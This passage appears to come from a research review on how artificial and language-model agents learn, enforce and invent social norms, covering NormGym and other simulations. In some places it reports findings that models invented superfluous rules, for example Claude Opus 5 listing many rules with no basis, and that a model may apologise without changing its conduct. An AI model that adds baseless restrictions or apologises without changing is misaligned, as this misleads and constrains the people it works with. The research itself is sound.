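Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games where they must do some unrewarded work and agree on which work to do. In the first, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour, but replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Half of the agents get a reward of 2 for red berries and 1 for the others, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for the others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which helps the others spot agents that eat without planting. In the second game, agents clean a river with two types of pollution, and apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one type.

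The baseline was the same learning agent without the classifier and its bonus. In 20 runs of the berry game, agents with classifiers planted more than half of the field in one colour on average and earned more total reward than the baseline agents, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. They also earned more in 10 runs of the cleaning game. They zapped about as often as the baseline agents in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain came from a change in whom they zapped. Results varied widely between runs, and Vinitsky and colleagues report no significance tests.

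Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved. The agents' loss can be estimated from the game's growth rule, under which a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mixture. In the table, the mixture's output is set at one berry per agent, and agents are assumed to eat everything that grows.

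| Field | Reward of agents that prefer red | Reward of agents that prefer green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each colour | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

The blue convention is much better than no convention, but agents earn a third less under it than under the red one. Agents that prefer green would gain nothing from a switch to red, so even a group that could negotiate might struggle to leave blue. The classifiers cannot detect that agents earn less under blue, because the public record shows whom agents zapped but not how much they earned.

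Later work supports the finding that a group's convention may not reflect its members' preferences. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes experiments in which 24 agents, each run by a language model, met in pairs and scored points for choosing the same name. The groups leaned towards particular names, although the models showed no such preference on their own. In a follow-up by Flint et al., interaction sometimes reversed the models' individual preferences.

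One remedy is to select sanctioning norms by their results. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (2023), an evolutionary process searched for norms that helped groups of learning agents do well. When the process favored simple norms, repeated runs found similar norms that were close to optimal for the group. This requires measuring the group's welfare, which Vinitsky and colleagues wanted to avoid because rewards may be private.

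### Why the classifier has to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 to 100 million steps. When they kept training them in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. This may be because agents stop doing what others punish, so the record no longer contains examples of that behavior and the classifier stops classifying it as wrong. IRON has a similar problem, since it cannot determine whether a norm is necessary if nobody breaks it.

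Freezing the classifier preserves the norm but prevents the agent from learning a different one. If a new type of vehicle needed priority, a frozen classifier would keep rewarding agents for enforcing the old rules. The design shows how agents can form norms during operation, but not how they could revise them later.

Agents that trained their classifiers only on sanctions they had seen themselves earned more than the baseline, but less than when they trained on the full public record.

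### Calculating the probability of a rule

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents begin with a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. They assume that the other agents share a set of norms, and they update the probabilities as they watch what the others do.

Suppose a newcomer gives a probability of 0.2 to the rule "do not pick apples on another agent's land". It expects agents to walk past such an apple 90% of the time if the rule exists and 50% of the time if it does not. After it sees three agents walk past, Bayes' rule gives:

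0.2 × 0.9³ / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.5³) = 0.1458 / 0.2458 = 0.59

If a fourth agent picked an apple, the probability that the rule exists would fall to 0.23. Suppose, however, that agents zap an apple-picker half the time when the rule exists and 5% of the time when it does not. The probability would then rise to 0.74 if another agent zapped the fourth agent, and fall to 0.13 if nobody did. A violation can therefore be strong evidence for a rule if the newcomer sees another agent punish it.

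Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions in this way, but their own agents learn only from behaviour. Each agent predicts what another agent that wants apples would do if it obeyed the rule and what it would do if there were no rule. An agent that passes up an apple it could easily have eaten provides more evidence of the rule than one that had no reason to go near it.

### What newcomers learn, and what they imagine

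Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one newcomer among three experienced agents in a world with apple fields, a river that gets dirty and marked territories. The experienced agents followed five norms, which included not taking apples from other agents' land and, for cleaners, cleaning the river when it was more than 30% dirty. The newcomer considered 68 candidate rules, started each at a probability of 0.05 and obeyed a rule once its probability reached 0.95. With the likelihoods from the example above, a rule would reach 0.95 after 11 avoidances in a row.

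After 300 steps, newcomers had learned 83% of the norms on average, but only 32% of the rules they had adopted were real norms. These figures imply that a typical newcomer had adopted about 13 rules, roughly nine of which nobody was following.

Some of the false rules were near-copies of real ones, such as cleaning the river at 40% dirt instead of 30%. Newcomers update each candidate rule separately, so a real rule that explains the behaviour does not count against a similar false one. Other false rules applied to situations that never arose. Because the cleaner kept the river clean, newcomers never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and some concluded that moving was forbidden above that level.

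Newcomers also missed a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. They gave it a probability of only about 0.4 because the farmer often failed to catch up with the cleaner, and they could not distinguish an agent that tried and failed to pay from one that had no duty to pay.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare the 300 steps with the millions that earlier agents needed to learn norms by trial and error. Much of this difference comes from what the agents know at the start. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomers have a list of possible rules and a model of how the world works, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' agents start with raw images and must also learn how to move usefully. Nobody has compared the two methods in the same game.

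### Planning around the rules

A newcomer that has learned a prohibition still pursues its own goals, but with a penalty for breaking the rule. An apple is worth 1, each action carries a penalty of 0.01 and a violation carries a penalty of 1, so a forbidden apple brings 1 − 0.01 − 1 = −0.01, and the agent looks for another. The penalties only just outweigh the apple's value in this weighted sum. If an apple were worth 2, the agent would take it despite the penalties.

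When an obligation comes into force, the agent stops collecting apples and plans the quickest way to fulfil it, while still avoiding prohibited actions. If several obligations apply, the agent handles them in the order they arose, so a trivial one would delay an urgent one that arose later.

Groups that followed all five norms earned more than groups with none, and far fewer of their apple fields dried up. The duty to clean the river helped a lot. The ban on picking apples from sparse fields helped much less, because agents had to give up apples now to save them for later.

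### Passing norms on

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether norms outlast the agents that first held them by simulating groups of six in which agents died at a fixed age and newcomers replaced them. Three agents knew the norms at the start. The ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600.

Newcomers had fewer chances to observe obligations because only one other agent shared their role. In this experiment, agents also chose at random every 10 steps which rules to obey, according to the probability they gave each rule. An agent that gave an obligation a probability of 0.9 had only a 0.9³ = 0.73 chance of pursuing it for 30 steps. Each time an agent gave up, the others saw evidence that the obligation did not exist. Agents might pass on an obligation more reliably if they pursued it until it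 was done.

Norms also emerged among three agents that began with no firm beliefs about any rule. Each occasionally tried one out, the others took this as evidence that it existed, and their beliefs converged without any sanctions. In about 8 of 13 runs, one of these norms was a useful duty to clean the river. In about 6, agents came to believe that they must not move while facing east. (The paper prints these shares as 0.61% and 0.46%, but with 13 runs they can only be proportions.)

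### How a pointless rule can help

Researchers call a ban on moving while facing east a "silly rule", a norm that a group enforces although it doesn't directly affect anyone's welfare. IRON would drop such a rule because breaking it causes no collisions. But Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) that a silly rule can help a group learn to enforce a useful one.

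Their agents collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it very hard to work out which berry was responsible. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- no rules
- an important rule, which forbids the poisonous berry
- a silly rule as well, which also forbids one harmless berry

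When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the other agents see it change colour. If an agent punishes this offender, the punisher gains 15 points and the offender loses 35. If an agent punishes an innocent agent, the punisher loses 20 points and the victim loses 35. The rules are fixed, but agents have to learn to enforce and obey them.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Groups in the other two conditions did, and they eventually earned more despite the reward they lost to punishment. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each condition and divided training into ten periods. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than groups with only the important rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, but this advantage did not last to the end of training. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remain significant after correction for multiple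 comparisons.

The silly rule, which forbids a second berry, helps agents learn because punishing is a general skill. An agent has to recognise an offender, chase it and aim, whichever rule the offender broke. With two forbidden berries, agents have more offenders to practise on early in training, so they punish reliably sooner and learn sooner to avoid both berries. Later in training, groups with the silly rule ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups without it, although twice as many colours were forbidden.

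Köster and colleagues also tested agents alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in this test early in training were much less likely to approach the poison later (correlation −0.86). Among populations that also had the silly rule, the correlation was −0.46 and not statistically significant, possibly because they all punished a lot.

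### What the extra rule costs

Every correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, since the offender loses 35 and the punisher gains 15. A poisoned agent loses 3 points for each berry it eats, so a punishment makes up for the group's loss only if it prevents agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned. Punishing an agent for eating a harmless berry doesn't directly prevent any poisoning, and its only benefit is the practice it gives. A mistaken punishment lowers the group's total by 55 points, about as much as eating 18 berries while poisoned.

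The silly rule is therefore most useful while agents are still learning and the important rule is hard to discover on its own. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found that the benefit tended to be larger with more colours of berry and a longer delay before the poison took effect, though not consistently. Dropping the silly rule once agents can enforce the important one could be risky, because some populations without the silly rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while none with it did. The experiments do not settle whether it is, because no population switched from one set of rules to another.

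The result also depends on a reward for punishing, worth almost four berries, that Köster and colleagues built into the game. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that such a reward could come from a motive to punish in line with the group. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports experiments with people in which one person divided a sum of money and another could penalise them. Paying the punisher made people less cooperative, except when they knew that punishers could penalise only those who kept everything. Köster's game has a similar safeguard, which a system that rewarded every penalty would lack, because an agent loses 20 points for punishing an innocent one.

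### Telling a rule from a habit

More recent experiments use language models, which have already learned many human norms from their training text. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 48 invented, arbitrary norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer run by a small language model answers difficult exam questions alongside two other agents. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer follows the hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response."

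Newcomers that had only a memory of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm. Adding a component that rewrote their messages to fit the norm helped, but how much it helped depended on the type of norm and the model the component used.

When the other agents also had irrelevant habits, such as adding a triangle to their messages, the newcomers copied these habits even when Wynn and colleagues penalised the copying. Newcomers that followed the real norm better also copied more of these habits. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomers made a similar mistake when they adopted rules that nobody was following.

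A newcomer cannot tell the norm from the habits by watching if every member of the group always follows both. It has to leave out one behaviour at a time and see whether the others still reply. Components that compared accepted messages with refused ones copied fewer habits. Learning from the penalties that other agents receive would save the newcomer many of these trials, but the language models that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *NormGym* learned mainly from their own penalties.

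## NormGym: a newcomer learning hidden rules while doing its own task

Li and colleagues published NormGym in November 2026 to test whether an agent can learn a group's hidden norm while pursuing its own task. They compare the agent to a new care home employee who has to learn unwritten rules while doing the job, such as how to walk around without disturbing the residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel.

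Li and colleagues call this ability normative competence. An agent that has it notices sanctions, works out which behaviour caused them, and adjusts its own conduct and what it sanctions in others. In NormGym, the newcomer can't sanction others because it can only move or wait.

### The task and the hidden norm

The newcomer is one of 6 to 10 agents on a grid laid out like a café, a bank or another public place. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. The other agents are scripted and have their own goals. Each agent's shirt colour (orange, green or blue) shows its social group. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross that everyone can see marks it for one step.

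The 50 norms are arbitrary, like those of Wynn and colleagues, and fall into four families.

| Family | Norms | What they restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where agents may go | Everyone must leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may move | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The shape of a queue | The queue zigzags away from the counter, starting to the right |
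| Allocation | 11 | Who may use a door, seat or area | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom one and blue by the right one |

The newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a penalty for each sanction. It earns 10 for each of its two goals and loses 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. If the norm forbids the bottom door, for example, they give the newcomer a seat close to that door. If the shortest route takes 20 steps and breaks the norm once, the newcomer loses 22 by taking it, compared with 3.5 on a permitted route of 35 steps, assuming no collisions on either.

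| Course of action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take the shortest route | 20 − 2 − 20 = −2 |
| Take the permitted route | 20 − 3.5 = 16.5 |
| Wait until the test ends after 100 steps | −10 |

The penalty is so large that an agent that knows the norm gains nothing by breaking it. NormGym therefore tests whether an agent can discover a norm, not how it would weigh the norm against a tempting goal. The prompt also states the penalty. *In Search of Machine Normativity* objects to experiments that supply payoffs this way, because they cannot show what language models would treat as important if no payoffs were given.

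### Learning, testing and joint success

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. At each step, it writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is.

The tests then use the newcomer's last guess, which it can no longer revise. Three tests take place in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in an unfamiliar layout. The newcomer wears each shirt colour once in each set. With 50 norms, this makes 300 test episodes per model.

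The main measure is joint success, the share of tests in which the newcomer reaches both goals without violations. Either condition alone would be too easy to meet. A route planner that ignores the norm reaches every goal but breaks the norm every time, and an agent that never moves can avoid violations.

Li and colleagues saw both problems when they trained a simple reinforcement-learning agent for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, its task success in the café was 100%, but its joint success was only 6.7%. With the penalties, the agent waited on 55% of its steps, its task success fell to 10.7%, and its joint success rose only to 8.0%.

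Joint success is also a much stricter measure than a low violation rate. An agent that obeys the norm in 99% of its decisions has only a 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 chance of making 30 decisions without a violation.

### The scores

The table shows joint success in the café by family, followed by the overall results. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

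| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best human on each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

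Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 4%. The three large models reached most of their goals, with task success of 86% to 96% in the café, so the tasks themselves were not the main difficulty.

The last row separates failures to learn a norm from failures to follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 84 of the 150 café tests when it had to learn the norm, but only 14 when the prompt stated it. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing the rule, not from poor planning or a refusal to comply. The gap is widest for queues. The model could form a queue when it knew the required shape, but it seldom worked out the shape for itself. Li and colleagues ran this control only on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the causes of the other models' failures are less certain.

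The human figure shows that people can solve most of the norms, which was its purpose, but not that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5. Fifty people attempted two norms each from a random selection of 25, or about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each. At least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25. The average success rate could have been as low as 22%, if only one person succeeded on each of those 22 norms, or as high as 88%, if everyone did.

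Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Each model learned each norm only once, and all six tests of a norm depend on that one attempt. With the same beliefs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5% on procedure norms in the café and 57.6% in unfamiliar layouts, which gives a rough idea of how noisy the scores are.

These scores are for models available in September 2026, and there appear to be no published NormGym results for newer ones. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 Sol on small programs with hidden rules and includes a similar control with known rules, but the programs have no community that enforces norms. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) reports that three methods for learning hidden rules from feedback raised GPT-6-Luna's score by only 1.8 to 5.0 points. This is weak evidence about NormGym, but it suggests that a newer model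 might not solve it.

### Learning from mistakes but not from watching

Li and colleagues tracked learning by having GPT-5.6 Sol compare each newcomer's stated belief with the true norm at every step. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the newcomers kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. Beliefs improved most after a newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents' permitted moves.

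In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it changed its belief only when one of its own moves drew a penalty. Even if the group punished only one violation in ten, the chance that all 173 would go unpunished would be 0.9¹⁷³, or about 1 in 80 million.

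Part of this failure may come from how newcomers receive their evidence. The published prompts report a newcomer's own penalties in text, and its memory keeps the last ten steps plus up to five earlier steps when it was penalized. Other agents' penalties appear only as crosses in the current image. The memory lists where the other agents were but not which had a cross, unless the newcomer mentioned it in its reasoning. Recording all agents' penalties in the same form would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

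Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. Watching is the more careful way to learn, but joint success does not count violations in the first 200 steps, so avoiding them does not improve the score, even though each one would inconvenience someone in a care home.

Experiments with group chats suggest that models can learn more from watching than NormGym implies. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave eight models transcripts of 38 chats whose members followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". Each model then wrote one message, with no sanctions to learn from. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm in 37% of chats without a hint, and in 84% when the prompt mentioned that a norm might apply. Claude Fable 5 improved from 47% to 82%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed.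 Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the messages and may have favoured its own.

NormGym's prompt already contains such a hint, so a missing hint cannot explain the low scores there. More likely, the scores are low because zigzag queues, unlike short answers, are not a familiar custom. The chats also present all the evidence as text, whereas a newcomer in NormGym has to connect positions, turns and crosses.

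*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) let the chats continue for up to eight turns and added sanctions. The more often Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saw others follow the norm before first breaking it, the less they broke it afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). Four open-weight models showed no such pattern. These correlations do not prove that the two models learned by watching, because a model might also break a norm late and rarely if the norm suits its usual style.

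### Beliefs with too many rules

A newcomer can also pass the tests with a partly false belief. Claude Opus 5 often ended the learning phase with four or more rules, although each community had only one norm. Of the rules it listed, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. For a queue that bends left, it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

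Such additions do not necessarily lower joint success, because a newcomer that avoids harmless cells can still reach its goals. But they still restrict the newcomer, much like the superfluous norms that LION removes from traffic rules.

To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely copying others, Li and colleagues took eight norms it had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as using the same exit or pausing after every move. The model still passed every test for six of the norms, but did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. In one of these two cases, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the other agents' pauses. The check covered only norms the model had already learned perfectly, so it may copy others more often when it is less sure of the rule.

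### Training on related norms

Li and colleagues also tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it in the café on the other 17, using a separate copy for each family. The table compares accuracy on four training exercises with joint success in the full game.

| Training exercise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
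| No training | | | 0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose an efficient, permitted move | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model improved on every exercise but could rarely use what it had learned in the full game. The best result was seven successes in 51 tests (13.7%). After training, the model still hardly revised its beliefs when it watched other agents.

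The exercises may be one reason, because each graded a single answer and none rewarded the model for keeping its written belief up to date over many steps. Larger models might also benefit more from the same training.

### Sanctions that are harder to read

NormGym's sanctions are unusually clear. Every violation immediately produces a cross that points to a single move, so one unpunished move disproves a supposed rule against it. If the group punished only half of all violations, a missing cross would just halve the odds that the rule exists.

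Wynn and colleagues, who also studied normative competence in October 2026, note that real sanctions are often faint and unexplained. People may fall silent, avoid an offender or stop cooperating, and online communities often remove messages without giving a reason. In their experiment, a message of up to 200 words can get the reply "No response." with no indication of what was wrong with it.

Newcomers with an added component for learning norms followed norms that required a symbol or fixed phrase about 61% of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count only 17%. Some of these failures may have occurred because the models counted poorly rather than because they hadn't learned the norm. Telling the models the norm, as Li and colleagues did, would distinguish these causes.

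The form of a sanction mattered in group chats too. In Jacniacki and Bilski's experiment, models backed down after 80% of direct criticisms but only 61% of mocking ones. An apology counted as backing down, but *In Search of Machine Normativity* warns that a language model may apologise without changing its behaviour.

Wynn and colleagues penalised the copying of irrelevant habits by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet had little room left for its answer or the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used to rewrite the newcomer's messages, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

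NormGym simplifies the community as well as its sanctions. Apart from the agents that ignore the norm during the learning phase, the scripted residents follow it perfectly, and they never disagree about what it requires. The norm also never changes. A newcomer whose beliefs stop improving after 50 steps might do much worse if the group changed its rule at step 100, but NormGym does not test this.

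## Rules written by language models

In NormGym, researchers write the norms and a language model has to discover them. Language models can also write norms, usually as ordinary sentences rather than condition-action pairs. A program can check one of IRON's traffic norms instantly, but the norm can refer only to the three cells in its grammar. A norm written as a sentence, such as "Be considerate of others in public spaces", can cover smoke, loud music, blocked doorways and other cases that nobody listed in advance.

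Rules written as sentences can be vague. For example, two people may disagree about whether a phone call in a café breaks a rule against being inconsiderate. Even a precise rule may be unenforceable. A rule that staff must arrive within 15 minutes is useless if nothing records arrivals or nobody acts on the records. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated town where agents run by language models could vote and make laws. In its first season, the town had a constitution, a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but reports had no effect and every crime went unpunished.

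### Norms that spread by conversation

CRSEC is an architecture that lets agents run by language models create norms and talk each other into following them. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*. It has four modules:

1. **Creation and representation.** A few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, each write five norms that suit their character description. Each norm has an importance score from 1 to 100 and a label for whether it describes what people usually do or what they ought to do.
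2. **Spreading.** An agent that sees someone break one of its norms may start a conversation about it. Entrepreneurs always do, while other agents decide according to their character. The listener then looks for a norm in the conversation. Agents can also infer norms from what they observe.
3. **Evaluation.** The agent checks that a new norm matches the conversation or observation it came from and has the right label. It rejects a norm that repeats or contradicts one it already holds.
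4. **Compliance.** The agent's norms become part of the prompts that produce its daily plan and its actions, although it can still ignore them.

When the importance scores of an agent's norms total more than 350, the agent groups similar norms and replaces each group with a general one. Most scores are between 80 and 100, so four or five norms usually trigger this step. Ren and colleagues took the idea from Morales and colleagues' work on compact normative systems. Merging sentences can lose information. In an example from Ren and colleagues' prompts, a ban on taking photos in public restrooms and a request to be considerate become "Respect personal boundaries and comfort in public spaces," so each agent has to decide whether taking a photo is allowed.

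### Ten residents in a café

Ren and colleagues tested CRSEC with ten agents, including three entrepreneurs, in the café of an existing simulated town. The residents disagreed about smoking, noise and tipping. All the entrepreneurs opposed indoor smoking and noise, while two supported tipping and one opposed it. Each of the five runs covered two simulated days, took about a week and cost more than $500.

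By the end of the second day, all the agents had adopted "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public" and were following both. Tipping after meals took longer to spread, but all three norms emerged in every run. More than 70% of agents accepted each norm within a quarter of a day, but compliance took nearly three-quarters of a day to reach that level, and longer for tipping. One smoker, Carlos, apologised and put out his cigarette when another resident complained, then smoked again 12 minutes later. After a second conversation he adopted the norm, and the next day he reminded someone else of it.

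CRSEC detects a conflict by asking a language model whether the behaviour an agent has observed clashes with that agent's norms. The number of conflicts rose and then fell almost to zero. Unlike a collision, a conflict is counted only if the observer holds a norm against the behaviour. Most residents started with no norms and could not detect any conflicts, so part of the early rise may reflect new norms rather than worse behaviour. Conflicts would also have disappeared if everyone had come to accept smoking, so the fall shows that residents came to agree but not that they were better off.

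Ren and colleagues did not run the town without CRSEC, so it is unclear how much the architecture contributed. Smoking bans already appear in language models' training text, and the character descriptions of seven of the ten residents included a dislike of smoking or concern about its harm. Tipping is a better test, because five residents supported it and five opposed it. Ren and colleagues credit its success to the two entrepreneurs who favoured it. Repeating the experiment with two entrepreneurs who oppose tipping would test this explanation.

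Thirty people also rated the agents' individual decisions, giving them an average of 5.63 out of 7. They noticed that the importance scores barely distinguished serious norms from minor ones. An agent whose norms clashed would therefore have little basis for choosing between them.

### Filling five slots before writing a sentence

CRSEC does not check whether anyone could enforce its norms. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, make this the main requirement. Their method, GNRS-Search, receives a goal, a list of the roles, places and actions in an organisation, and a list of the records it keeps. Before writing any prose, it fills five slots:

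- **scope**: whom and what the rule covers
- **trigger**: when it applies
- **norm**: what it requires or forbids
- **evidence**: which records show whether people complied
- **procedure**: how the organisation handles exceptions, enforcement and appeals

Candidates for the slots come from templates, the two lists and a language model's suggestions. A filter removes suggestions that the lists do not support. In one of the tests, each slot had between four and nine candidates on average, which gives about 11,000 possible rules.

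GNRS-Search explores them in 200 random steps. Each step proposes a change, such as replacing the content of one slot, adjusting a number, or changing the trigger and the evidence together. The method then scores the new draft:

score = weighted sum of features − penalty if the rule cannot be carried out

The features include how well the draft fits the goal, whether the available records support it and whether its procedure is complete. The search always accepts an edit that raises the score. It accepts one that lowers the score with probability exp(change in score / 0.08), which helps it escape drafts that no single edit can improve.

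For example, suppose a draft rule that can be carried out has a weighted sum of 0.80. A change raises the sum to 0.90 but makes the rule depend on a record that does not exist. An illustrative penalty of 0.30 lowers the score to 0.60, so the search accepts the change with probability exp(−0.20 / 0.08) ≈ 0.08.

### One attendance rule

One goal is to coordinate restaurant shifts so that records show when staff arrive and leave. The first draft requires unspecified "members" to check in and out, describes the evidence in general terms, and includes almost no procedure.

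The search then names waiters, cooks and duty managers to make the scope more specific. It adds a 15-minute arrival window to the trigger and replaces the general evidence with the movement, check-in and check-out logs. Candidates for the procedure include a manager's review and a way to correct mistakes. A draft that relies on timestamps from an "attendance system" scores lower because the restaurant has no such system. Finally, the method turns the slots into prose and polishes it, rejecting any rewording that drops an essential person, action or record.

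The finished attendance rule scored 4.6 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.6 for a rule that a language model wrote directly. However, the attendance rule failed the separate feasibility check, which requires an average score of at least 0.50 across the items in a rule. Each item gets full credit if the records support it directly and partial credit if they support it indirectly. The attendance rule averaged 0.475, partly because no record directly supported the term "shift".

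### Better prose, but not always enforceable

Kong and colleagues wrote 116 goals. They used 16 to tune the method, 88 for the main test and 12 to test it in an unfamiliar setting. A language model, GPT-5.1, rated each rule for specificity, executability, fluency, readability and faithfulness to its goal. The table gives the results for the 88 goals in the main test.

| Method | Rubric quality | Passed the feasibility check |
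|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the rule directly | 68.8% | 0% |
| Adapted version of CRSEC's norm-writing prompt | 63.2% | 2.7% |
| GNRS-Search | 81.0% | 51.1% |
| GNRS-Search without a language model's suggestions | 67.2% | 77.3% |
| GNRS-Search with random candidates | 79.9% | 36.0% |

The rise from 68.8% to 81.0% equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Nearly half of the rules still failed the feasibility check. The language model's suggestions made the rules richer but added details that the records did not support.

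Choosing good candidates may account for only a small part of the gain in quality. In the last row, using random candidates lowered quality by only about one point, although far fewer rules were feasible. Polishing may explain much of the improvement, since rules rendered directly from the slots in another test scored only about 50%. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rules, direct prompting scored higher on quality than GNRS-Search (84.1% to 81.5%), but none of the directly prompted rules passed the feasibility check.

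People broadly agreed with the automatic ratings. Three annotators who did not know which method had produced each rule gave GNRS-Search an average of 4.20 out of 5 and direct prompting 3.44. In a separate check of 48 tasks, people judged 75.0% of the GNRS-Search rules executable, compared with 81.3% of those made without a language model's suggestions.

All these tests measure whether an organisation could enforce a rule. None involved agents acting under the rules, so they don't show whether waiters would arrive on time or whether the 15-minute window would be fair to someone with a long commute.

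### Laws written as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write their laws as short computer programs, which the simulation enforces. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round. The fish left after each catch double, up to the lake's capacity. Agents can propose laws that change catch limits, penalties, savings, the shared treasury or who belongs to the group. A program tests each proposal and shows its immediate effects before the agents vote. Laws that win a majority stay in force.

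Rehm ran 40 simulations with laws and 40 without in each of three conditions, using eight language models. When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of groups with laws (30 of 40) reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws (21 of 40). This is promising but weak evidence, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

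Laws did not help significantly when fish were scarce. In the harshest condition, the lake could eventually supply only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents. One group in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did without them. Agents often proposed removing members but almost always voted these proposals down.

Support for removing an agent depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm varied when one law took effect. Only 8.3% of votes supported it when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, compared with 54.7% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. About two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so lack of awareness alone does not explain the higher support.

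In the harshest condition, a treasury of 100 units raised the number of successful groups from one to 11, and so did letting agents reason at length before acting. Ten of the 11 successful groups with the treasury kept all their members, while all 11 whose agents reasoned at length succeeded by removing members. Rehm's main measure rates both outcomes as equally good because nobody starved.

### Rules evolved from outside

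*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model separate from the agents to repeatedly revise a set of written rules, keeping the versions that score highest in simulation. Six agents in two teams collect materials for building projects, and every ten turns the agent that has contributed least is eliminated. The score is 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict.

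Instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt, knowing the objective, scored 0.332, and the evolved rules scored 0.556. The evolved rules are concrete and ranked by priority. For example, an agent carrying materials must deposit them before it moves on or talks.

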